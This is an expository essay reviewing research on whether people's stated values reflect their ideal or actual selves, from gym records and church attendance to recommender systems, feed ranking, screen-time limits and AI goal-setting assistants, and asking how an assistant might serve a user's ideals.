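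An assistant can test for this by asking in more than one way. It could ask him about reading time one month and about leaving his evenings alone another month, or offer the novel, the videos and no suggestion as equal options. If his answer stays the same, it is better evidence of what he would endorse. If it changes with the wording, he probably has no settled preference yet, and the assistant should not hold him to either answer. It could leave autoplay off, keep the novel within easy reach and ask again after he has tried a few evenings of each.

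## Do value reports describe the ideal self or the actual one?

The wording of a question affects what people say they value, but this does not show which self they mean when simply asked. An assistant that follows the father's words should seldom disagree with one that follows his logs if people usually mean the actual self, but the two will disagree often, and nearly always in the same direction, if people usually mean the ideal self.

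If people describe their actual selves, their mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, and any tendency to exaggerate should fade when there is nobody to impress. If they describe their ideal selves, they should overstate their admirable behavior even when they answer in private, and they should exaggerate most about the traits they most want to have. So a man with no wish to be fit should report his exercise fairly accurately.

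People should also give different answers when asked separately about their ideal and actual selves. That difference alone proves little, since most people know that they fall short of their hopes, as their lists on the Selves Questionnaire show. The answers to an ordinary question that specifies neither self need to be compared with both sets to see which they resemble more.

Researchers can check people's reports of their behavior against records, but no record shows what people value. The best tests are therefore about exercise, churchgoing and generosity, and they provide only indirect evidence about values.

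### Exercise reports and gym records

In February 2014, Brenner and DeLamater emailed 1,200 randomly chosen undergraduates at a large Midwestern university about a "Student Daily Life Study." They hid the survey's exercise questions among questions about libraries and the student union. Students reported how many of the past seven days they had worked out and how many of those days they had used the university's gyms. They also rated how important exercise was to them from 0 to 10.

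Over the next five days the students sent a text message whenever they started a new activity. The researchers waited until the end before asking to see records from the ID cards that students scan to enter the gyms, and 285 agreed.

| How students reported | Days at campus gyms, as reported | Days in the card records |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about the past seven days | 1.74 | 1.08 |
| Text messages over the next five days | 0.92 | 0.85 |

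The students overstated their gym visits by about 60 percent in a survey, yet reported them accurately in texts that just said what they were doing. General carelessness or dishonesty would have affected the texts too. The survey also produced a higher figure for exercise on or off campus, with 2.78 days over a seven-day week against 1.14 days over five days of texts. At the rate in the texts, a full week would have included about 1.6 days of exercise.

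The students who exaggerated were also the ones the ideal-self reading would predict. Among students with no gym visits on record, those who claimed to have gone rated exercise as more important to them than did those who said they hadn't. Students who exaggerated cared about exercise as much as students who truthfully reported exercising.

This is good evidence that valuing an activity makes people overreport it. It is weaker evidence that the students were describing an ideal, because Brenner and DeLamater did not ask how often they would like to exercise. A student who usually goes to the gym three times a week may answer "three" without remembering that he skipped two visits. He cares about exercise and overreports it, but he is describing his actual self slightly inaccurately. The students also had no interviewer to impress, but they were still partly observed, since the researchers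 knew who they were and had promised them $50.

A second part of the study suggests that an audience does matter. Half the students received texting instructions with an extra sentence in bold, saying that the researchers were specifically interested in physical fitness. The sentence affected students who cared little about exercise, although Brenner and DeLamater had expected it to send the keenest ones to the gym. They report that it raised the odds of exercising nearly twentyfold for a student who rated exercise 0 out of 10, but made no significant difference across all the students. They suggest that the unenthusiastic students were living up to what their university expected of them, which would make this an effect of the ought self.

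### Church attendance

For decades, Americans have told pollsters that they go to church more often than they do. Brenner (2011), in *Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity?*, compared ordinary surveys with time diaries from 14 countries. In a time diary, people list what they did during a day without being asked about church. Legally Sociable's *New study on American church attendance* (2010) reports a gap of 10 to 18 percentage points between the two methods in the United States and a similar gap in Canada. In the other countries, the two methods gave largely the same results.

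Poor memory should inflate reported church attendance in every country. Brenner concludes, in the university announcement *Pray tell* (2010), that Americans may be exceptional in their religious identity but not in their behavior. But in countries where many people think of themselves as churchgoers, neighbors also approve of churchgoing, so comparing countries cannot separate aspiration from a wish to look good.

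Comparing each person's survey answer with their own diary is more informative. *Identity Importance and the Overreporting of Religious Service Attendance* (2011) had to estimate diary answers statistically for Americans who had only taken the survey. Canada's 2005 General Social Survey collected both from the same people, and *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada* (Brenner, 2012) used the 2,816 whose diaries covered a Sunday. Of the 551 who said they attended services at least once a week, 309 had listed no service in their diary.

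Some people who claimed weekly attendance but recorded no service in their diaries had probably missed a single Sunday, or attend three weeks out of four and round up. Even if that explains a quarter of the mismatches, about 42 percent of those claiming weekly attendance would still be overreporting. Among people whose diaries included no service, those who called their religious beliefs very important had 67 times the odds of claiming weekly attendance of those who called them unimportant. This figure is less dramatic than it looks, because people who don't care about religion have little reason to claim that they attend, and a devout woman who was ill that Sunday counts as an overreporter.

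Brenner also predicted that religion would matter as much to overreporters as to people who had actually attended church. He found no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the groups are alike. It is consistent with devout people having anywhere from a small fraction of less devout people's odds of overreporting to about 11 times those odds. The range is probably this wide because so few people who consider religion unimportant claim to attend weekly.

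The 309 described a Sunday without church in the diary early in the telephone interview, then said near the end that they went every week. They may have wanted to impress the interviewer, but anyone consciously trying to pass as a churchgoer would have had reason to include a service in the diary. It seems more likely that the diary made them think about their Sunday, while the attendance question made them think about what sort of people they are.

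### How much is a wish to look good?

If people exaggerate to win approval, those who most want approval should exaggerate most. Crutzen and Göritz (2011), in *Does social desirability compromise self-reports of physical activity in web-based research?*, found no sign of this in a representative sample of 5,495 Dutch people. Their scores on the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which catches people who claim rare virtues and deny common faults, were unrelated to how much physical activity they reported online. But the researchers had no record of how active these people really were, so high scorers could still have exaggerated if low scorers were in fact more active.

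*Identifying bias in self-reported pro-environmental behavior* (2023) is harder to interpret. In one experiment, 385 people answered questions about preventing litter. Some answered directly. Others saw a list of statements and said only how many were true of them, so nobody could tell which ones. Researchers estimate how common a behavior is by comparing these counts with counts from people whose list omits the statement about it. Direct questions produced much higher reports of preventing litter than this method did (by 0.53 standard deviations), and people with a stronger environmentalist identity appeared to account for the difference.

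This result fits both explanations. People reported less when nobody could trace the answer to them, as we would expect if they had been trying to look good. But those with the strongest identity exaggerated most, and a person who gives only a number has no chance to affirm who he is, to others or to himself.

The paper's other experiment comes close to testing a proposal that Brenner and DeLamater made but did not try. They suggested asking people about their aspirations first, in the hope that they would then feel less need to claim an identity when asked about their behavior. The experiment, part of the environmental study, tested whether asking 951 people questions such as an environmentalist identity scale would affect their later reports, and the answers hardly changed. This result is not encouraging, but the proposal may still work, because an identity scale does not ask people how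 they would like to behave.

When money is at stake, some people clearly do fake fairness. *Moral hypocrisy* describes four studies with 320 participants, some of whom divided money with another person after saying how it should be divided. People were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who had fooled himself about his own fairness would not have needed that loophole. The hypocrites also tended to value conformity, which fits a wish to appear moral to others. The father has no money at stake when he talks to an assistant, but he might have similar reasons to shade the truth if his wife could read the conversation.

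### Predicting one's own good deeds

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) tested the same gap by asking people what they were going to do. They asked Cornell students to predict their own behavior and that of their peers, then found out how students really behaved. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports these results:

| Good deed | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actual |
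|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students were fairly realistic about other people and much too hopeful about themselves. In another experiment, they expected to give about half of a $5 fee to charity and thought others would give $1.80. The average gift was $1.53, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001). The donations totaled $19.89, which implies that only 13 students faced the real choice, so this result is weak evidence without the other experiments.

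Dunning thinks people predict others' behavior from circumstances and their own from their intentions and character. In one study he describes, students said they would be about 90 percent likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether alone or in a group, but 50 percent helped when alone and 23 percent in a group. He also cites research in which students saw the person someone is aiming to be as a bigger part of themselves than of other people. This suggests that a question about the self may bring the ideal self to mind.

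These predictions were still informative. In one of the voting studies, students' predictions correlated .51 with whether they voted. Predictions by a peer who knew five facts about the student's view of the election did almost as well (.48). Predictions can therefore be far too optimistic on average and still indicate who is more likely to act. If the father says he will read this month and his brother says he won't, the father is more likely to read, though his chances may still be low.

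The error varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer candies than they had predicted a week earlier, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away as many as they had predicted.

People sometimes behave better than they expect to. In two experiments with 1,839 and 1,381 participants, Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad gave Canadians and Americans a mathematics task on which they could cheat. Urban (2024) reports in *Published in JESP* that people who did the task cheated much less than others predicted they themselves would (differences of 0.69 and 0.72 standard deviations). Few people see cheating as part of their ideal self, so people who answered from their ideals should have predicted too little cheating. The result did not carry over to a different test of honesty, and participants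 still expected other people to cheat much more than they themselves would. But it rules out the claim that people always describe their ideal self when asked about themselves.

### What value questionnaires measure

People answering a value questionnaire typically rate how important something is as a guide in their lives, not how often they do things like go to the gym. Their ratings are therefore about standards. The father could truthfully rate attentiveness to his children as extremely important after a week of ignoring them. The usual worry about these questionnaires is instead that people rate kindness highly because it sounds good.

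Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Value priorities and social desirability*, compared two explanations of why people who give socially desirable answers also favor certain values. One is that these people have a style of answering, in which case they should rate all values as more important and copy the priorities of those around them. The other is that their answers reflect what they want from life. They should then favor values that keep relationships smooth, such as conformity, security, benevolence and tradition, and care less about values that can disturb the peace, such as pleasure, excitement, independence, achievement and power.

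The researchers gave the Marlowe-Crowne scale and a value survey to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. They summarize their findings in the paper's title as "much substance, some style." Both groups showed the second pattern. The researchers found weak evidence that people with high desirability scores rated values in general as more important, and no evidence that they copied others.

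Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, repeated the test with 224 Italians, most of them young, and measured impression management and self-deception separately. Impression management was again associated with values that favor social harmony, while self-deception was related to values differently. A single desirability score can mix the two, so a researcher who used one could not tell whether the father was flattering himself or trying to impress his listener.

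These results do not fully rule out exaggeration in value questionnaires. People gain most by claiming the values their culture most admires, so exaggeration would produce part of the same pattern. Someone eager for approval would rate benevolence above power whether or not he cared about benevolence. The evidence that people did not copy the priorities around them counts against this explanation, but both samples were small and one consisted of future social workers.

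### Why correcting for social desirability can make things worse

Some researchers try to solve this by measuring social desirability and statistically removing it from people's value ratings. This works only if the desirability scale measures nothing but bias. A woman who cares about kindness will probably try to be patient and avoid gossip, so she can honestly claim several of the virtues that such a scale counts as signs of bias. The correction then lowers her kindness rating because of habits that come from her kindness.

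A simplified example shows how much damage this can do. Let V be how much someone really cares about kindness and B be exaggeration, and suppose that the two are unrelated. Let c be how strongly caring about kindness raises the person's score on the desirability scale:

Kindness rating = V + B

Desirability score = cV + B

The correction subtracts the part of the rating that the desirability score predicts. Suppose that how much people really care (V) has a variance of 1 and how much they exaggerate (B) has a variance of 0.25. The uncorrected rating then correlates .89 with real caring.

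| c | Correlation of the corrected rating with real caring |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | .89 |
| 0.5 | .71 |

If the scale measures only exaggeration (c = 0), the correction is perfect. At c = 0.25 the correction doesn't improve the ratings, and above that it makes them worse. Schwartz and colleagues' results suggest that c is above zero for values like benevolence, but they don't show how large it is.

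The correction can also remove evidence of the ideals that a designer might want to serve. If the father rates attentiveness highly because he longs to be an attentive man, that longing may also raise his desirability score, and correcting for the score would then remove the longing from his reported values.

### Whether values predict behavior

If value ratings described the actual self, people who rated a value highly should also act on it more. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found in three studies that this depends on the value:

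| How strongly the value relates to behavior that expresses it | Values |
|---|---|
| Strongly | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderately | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Only marginally | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

The father's remark about his children expresses benevolence, or caring for the people one is close to. Benevolence is in the bottom group, which seems at first to support the ideal-self reading, since nearly everyone admires kindness and many people may claim it without practicing it.

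Bardi and Schwartz suggest that the differences may come from social norms. People help their relatives and get to work on time partly because others expect it, so even those who care little about these things do them. Few norms require skydiving, so most people who do it want to. On this account, the link between valuing benevolence and acting benevolently is weak because some people behave better than their values require, and it does not show that anyone overstated how much they value kindness.

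Correlations between value ratings and behavior cannot settle whether the ratings describe the ideal self or the actual one. If everyone claimed to be twice as kind as they are, the kindest people would still have the highest ratings, and the correlation would be perfect. A correlation can also be low because almost everyone rates benevolence near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with behavior.

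Acquaintances provide another check, because they see what someone does. Self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings agree about as closely on broad value contrasts, such as whether a person prefers novelty to tradition, as they do on personality traits. They agree less on specific values. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that acquaintances' ratings of someone's values were as stable over three years as the person's own ratings, so acquaintances do not seem to be making a new guess each time.

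This somewhat favors the actual self. But the father's friends have also heard him praise long books, and that may be why they rate him as valuing reading. His children would judge his attentiveness better than friends who mainly know how he talks about it.

### Language models' stated principles and choices

Language models show a similar gap. *Alignment Revisited* compared the principles that models endorsed in general with their choices in specific cases, using 23 general questions, each worded ten ways. After agreeing that language models should avoid gender stereotypes, a model had to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of following a given principle shifted by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both. Not every shift was a failure to live up to a principle. One question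 asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a later case involved sacrificing two, which could reasonably change the answer.

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, for every pairing of 32 qualities. Honesty won 84 percent of its comparisons on average, and pride won 10 percent. Moral qualities ranked first as a group, at 62 percent, just ahead of having a clear idea of oneself, at 61 percent. Nearly half of the clear choices by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed when the two options swapped places, so the preferences were partly an effect of layout. Developers also train assistants to be honest and helpful, so an assistant that ranks these qualities first may only be repeating what it was trained to value. Yazan did not test whether the models acted on their choices. The results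 are not evidence about people, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will act on the values it reports.

### A study that would decide the matter

The best-supported claim is that when people report or predict admirable behavior, they often describe someone better than the records show. In the studies of exercise, churchgoing and littering, this was most true of people who cared about being that kind of person. The wish to impress others explains some of the overstatement, but probably not most of it. The evidence also suggests that people who say they care about something usually do, but it doesn't establish how often they act on it. An assistant should therefore treat the father's remark as good evidence of the standard he sets for himself, but poor evidence of how he actually spends his evenings.

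None of these studies can say whether such people were describing their hopes or were wrong about their habits, because none of them asked about both and then compared the answers with a record. A better study would ask the same people how important reading is to them, how often they read and how often they would ideally read. Khambatta and colleagues' separate ratings of what people actually and ideally wanted to read show that the distinction is easy to put into a question. The researchers would then record people's reading for several months, including paperbacks, and estimate:

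Importance rating = a + b × (reading they believe they do) + c × (reading they would ideally do)

If b is large and c is near zero, people rate a value by what they think they are like, and if the reverse is true, they rate it by what they hope to be. The researchers would need to recruit enough people whose habits and hopes differ. Keen readers often want to read even more, so the effects of habits and hopes would otherwise be hard to separate. Comparing the record with what people believe they do would identify those who are mistaken about their own habits.

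Two random assignments would test the remaining explanations. In the first, half the participants would answer anonymously, to measure how much people exaggerate for an audience. In the second, half would answer the question about their ideal first. If Brenner and DeLamater are right, this half should give lower and more accurate reports of what they read, because they have already had the chance to say who they want to be.

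## Are people better off when a system serves their ideals?

Even if a careful study showed that the father is describing a hope when he says he values long books, it would not show that he benefits from an assistant that acts on that hope. He might be glad to have the novel at ten o'clock, or he might lose the one hour when nobody expects anything of him.

The most direct evidence comes from Khambatta and colleagues, who built one recommendation system to serve people's actual preferences and another to serve their ideal ones.

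### An experiment with two recommendation systems

In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. They rated how much they actually and ideally wanted to read each article, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict people's actual and ideal preferences for 10 of the articles from their read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42. The models were moderately accurate. Their top-ranked article was among the person's own top three at least 55 percent of the time, compared with the 30 percent expected from guessing.

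In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered questions about the 42 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. Participants judged the recommendation and chose between reading that article and reading one drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the groups' reactions would not depend on who had been willing to read it.

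Both tailored systems beat random recommendations on every measure. They often picked the same article for someone, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. For example, the system serving ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual preference served | Ideal preference served |
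|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
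| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ratings are on seven-point scales, and all the differences are statistically significant. People whose ideals the system served were less keen to read the article and enjoyed it less, but they felt they had gained more from it. Sixty percent of them preferred a random draw from the same ten articles to the system's choice.

The comparison between the two systems was also somewhat uneven. Khambatta and colleagues used the training data to check how well each system served its intended preference when their recommendations differed. On the 100-point scale of what people actually wanted, the actual-preference system's articles scored only about 4 points higher than the ideal-preference system's (56.5 against 52.1). On the scale of what they ideally wanted, the ideal-preference system's articles scored about 15 points higher (65.1 against 50.3).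 People therefore gave up little of what they actually wanted when the system served their ideals. A video platform with years of the father's viewing history could probably find something much more tempting than a paternity scandal, so serving his ideals there might mean a larger loss of enjoyment.

### Whether feeling better off is being better off

The experiment's main weakness is that "better off" and "well spent" are self-reports, which may reflect the same ideal self that the system was serving. A man who thinks he should know more about pensions will tend to say that an article about pensions did him good, whether or not he saves any more money after reading it.

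Before reading, people given ideal-preference articles expected to benefit more than the other group did, by 0.69 points. After reading, the difference was 0.71 points. They may have predicted their reactions accurately, or they may have judged the article by its headline both times. The difference was only 0.18 points when people were asked whether they would use the service again, which is closer to a decision than to a verdict on the article.

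However, participants said they enjoyed the worthier articles less, which someone trying to flatter himself might not have admitted. The benefits they reported also did not depend on whether they had chosen to read the article. The experiment is good evidence that people approve of having their ideals served, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from it.

The willingness to pay was also hypothetical. Khambatta and colleagues counted any answer above $15 a month as $15, and almost half the people in their pilot study said they would pay nothing. Each participant read one assigned article and answered right afterward. The researchers didn't check whether people tired of financial advice after a week or whether any of them followed it.

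### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

On a social media feed, what someone sees day after day matters more than a single choice. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

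Compared with the chronological tweets, the engagement-ranked ones expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Users liked them slightly better overall (0.06) but liked the political ones less (−0.18). So the ranking conflicted with what people said they wanted mainly on political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets for each user, putting first the ones the user said they wanted. The top ten contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-ranked feed, and had made the user happier. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's own side also fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A feed that followed people's stated wishes could leave them calmer but more insulated from disagreement.

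That drawback may be avoidable. The researchers had only 20 tweets per user, about half of them selected for engagement, so they may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. In a study by Kim and colleagues, the feeds that 20 participants assembled contained about as much content from the other political side as an engagement-ranked feed did.

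The two studies used different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Milli and colleagues asked about tweets one at a time, while Kim and colleagues had people choose values for a whole feed. Someone may say yes to a tweet with a cruel joke about the other party without considering such jokes part of their ideals.

Nobody used the re-ranked feed in Milli and colleagues' study, so the study cannot show how it would have affected people. Other researchers have tested altered feeds on users, though not always to serve the users' own aims. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, shows that large trials on real feeds are feasible, but the researchers set the goals, and most of the altered rankings were designed to reduce polarization. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked people's own feeds by values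 that mattered to them, but its first experiment tested whether they could tell such a feed from their usual one, and they might be able to do that without benefiting from it.

Trials in which people declare their own goals are much smaller. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) added a tool to YouTube Shorts that lets users say what they want to see more of or avoid. The tool removes unwanted videos and inserts wanted ones. It also searches for and "likes" suitable videos in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm learns from users' declared wishes as well as their habits. While users scroll, the tool occasionally asks whether a video fits what they said they wanted.

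Fifteen people tried it over ten days. Eight used the full tool, and seven used a version in which they had to update their preferences and realign the feed themselves.

| Measure | Full tool | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes made to a preference, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Feeling of control over the feed (rating) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

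The tool clearly gave people more of what they had asked for. One person with the manual version forgot it existed. Users of the full tool also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, only a large difference would have been significant.

The tool may also have done little to serve its users' ideals. They mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or the Champions League, and seldom for changes in how they used the app. Someone who asks for more football is telling the system what they like, without saying what sort of person they hope to be.

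*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) let 15 users of the social network Bluesky build whole feeds from written descriptions of their intentions. Over several weeks, participants found new material, filtered out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic, and felt more in charge. They also had to work harder than they were used to, and some struggled. The study had no comparison group. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) suggests that feeds people describe for themselves might improve mental health and attention, but leaves testing this to longer studies.

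### Limits that people set for themselves

The strongest field evidence concerns a simpler ideal, spending less time on one's phone. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their future screen time and measured what happened. In a policy brief of the same name, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe the experiment again and discuss its implications for regulation.

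The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for particular apps. The researchers guided these people toward limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal, but did not pay them to set any. Limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before facing that day's temptation.

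Eighty-nine percent of those offered limits used them. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 percent, over 12 weeks, and the reduction did not fade. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. These results are harder to dismiss as flattering self-description than a rating of "better off," because the phone recorded the minutes and people kept the limits after the novelty wore off.

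The gains in well-being were much smaller. The limits raised an overall index of well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. The researchers paid another group $2.50 for every hour they cut. That group reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, and their index rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in concentration. Neither group reported significant changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, but they had cut down for at most six weeks when the researchers surveyed them.

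So people can want their ideal served, act on it and offer to pay for it, and still feel only slightly better. This may be because a limit removes something without replacing it. If the father's video app closes at eleven, he may read, but he may also finish the spreadsheet. Limits can at least be more selective. El Malki and colleagues describe MyTime, a scheduling tool that cut usage by 21 percent for apps people thought were a poor use of their time and left usage of the apps they valued unchanged.

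People also differ widely from the average. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for an average of 48 minutes of social media use a day, but for less than 10 minutes in 22 percent of people and more than 100 in 13 percent. An assistant that limited everyone's videos would also restrict many users who don't have this problem.

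### Assistants that help people pursue goals

Conversational assistants can go beyond blocking an app and help someone decide what to aim for. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals in one of three ways. One group just typed in their goals. A second first answered written questions about their work and priorities, including whether they wanted each goal or felt they should pursue it. The third talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, an AI coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

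Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to Leon averaged 3.45, those who had answered the written questions 3.34, and those with no help 3.02. Only the difference between the Leon group and the group with no help was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the coach helped more than the written questions.

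If the coach had helped people find goals they cared about more, they should have scored higher on self-concordance, the degree to which someone pursues a goal for their own reasons rather than under pressure, but they did not. They did feel more answerable for their progress, and this feeling statistically explained the coach's small advantage over the questionnaire. In Higgins's terms, Leon may have worked more by adding a duty than by serving an ideal. People who feel answerable to a coach also have a reason to tell it they are doing well, and the trial measured progress only by participants' own reports.

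An assistant can also weaken people's commitment to an ideal by turning it into a better goal. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), goals written by a language model scored higher than people's own goals on the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable (4.69 against 3.70). But people felt less committed to the model's goals (4.53 against 6.05 on a seven-point scale) and less ownership of them (4.19 against 6.22). If the assistant turns "read more" into "finish 40 pages by Thursday," the father may be less motivated to do it, even if the goal is better by those criteria. Helping people write their own goals seems less harmful, but it may not motivate them either. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 543 people, found that a chatbot's guidance and feedback improved people's goals and plans but didn't make people more committed to them.

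The fact that people follow an assistant's advice does not show that it benefits them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of British adults talk to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Of those who discussed their health, careers or relationships with it for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. In the long run, their well-being improved no more than that of people who had only chatted with it.

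Giving an assistant more information about its user does not seem to be enough either. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions personalized through memory or a survey. In the first session, people took less advice from the personalized versions, though those in the survey group gradually caught up. People in all groups found the chatbot more useful over time, but personalization did not speed this up.

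### The possible harm of reminders

Higgins's experiments suggest that an assistant that keeps bringing up an unmet ideal may leave its user dejected. No published trial appears to have tested this in an AI product by varying how often an assistant mentions such an ideal and measuring how users feel. *Compass* comes closest, since it repeatedly prompts people to compare their feed with what they said they wanted. Its users found it easy to use and became less likely to reject its prompts as the sessions went on. But Barua and colleagues measured usability and control, not distress, and being shown too few astronomy videos doesn't imply a flaw in the user's character.

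The screen-time experiment offers some indirect reassurance. People who reached a limit got a message that they had used up the time they had allowed themselves, and as a group they did not become significantly more depressed or anxious. But they also spent less time on social media, which could have offset any harm from the messages. The average could also hide a minority who felt worse after each message.

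A proper test would first measure how far people think they are from an ideal, then randomly assign them to one of three assistants. One would mention the ideal every evening, one would mention it once a week, and one would never mention it but would hold back work messages and leave autoplay off. If Higgins is right, the nightly reminders should do the most harm to people who think they are furthest from the ideal. The third assistant matters most because it could serve the father's ideal without repeatedly telling him that he falls short of it.

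### Outcomes that would show a real benefit

To tell whether people are better off or are only describing themselves flatteringly, researchers need outcome measures that do not depend entirely on how people like to see themselves. Each of the obvious measures could still mislead them.

| Outcome | Sign that the father has benefited | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use | He keeps his reading nights for months after the trial ends | He may have forgotten that the setting is on |
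| Paid commitment | He pays to keep the arrangement after a free month | He may be paying to feel like a reader |
| Other people's reports | His daughter, who knows nothing of the trial, says he listens more | She may only have noticed that he is home earlier |
| Health or learning | He sleeps longer, or can explain what he has read | His workload may have eased at the same time |

A comparison group would deal with the last problem, and measuring several outcomes together would help with the others. If he pays for the arrangement and sleeps better, and his daughter finds him more attentive, vanity is unlikely to explain all three.

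Measuring continued use takes time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that short experiments usually get the direction of an effect right. At Netflix, for example, decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments. But the experts named changes to content quality as one exception, and serving people's ideals is likely to involve such changes. When Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern at YouTube, which in 2012 began ranking videos by viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, but more users stayed in the long run.

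On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. A two-week trial of an assistant that offers novels could therefore miss most of the assistant's effect, including when people give up on it.

Returning to a product is ambiguous, because people also return to things they wish they could leave. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what people would choose in advance. If a feature is engaging but not addictive, people will want to allow themselves more of it in future, and if it is addictive, they will want to restrict it. Researchers could apply the same test to an assistant by having it switch itself off after three months and seeing who turns it back on. Even then, some people may leave because the assistant worked, like a father who now reads every evening and no longer needs anyone to offer him the book.

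The choice of outcomes also depends on a view of what is good for him. A trial that measured only learning and sleep would tend to favor the novel, and one that measured only enjoyment would favor the videos, since participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study got more enjoyment from the articles they actually wanted. Half a point of enjoyment on a seven-point scale is a real loss to a tired man. If he gives it up every night for a year, he should benefit in some way beyond thinking better of himself.
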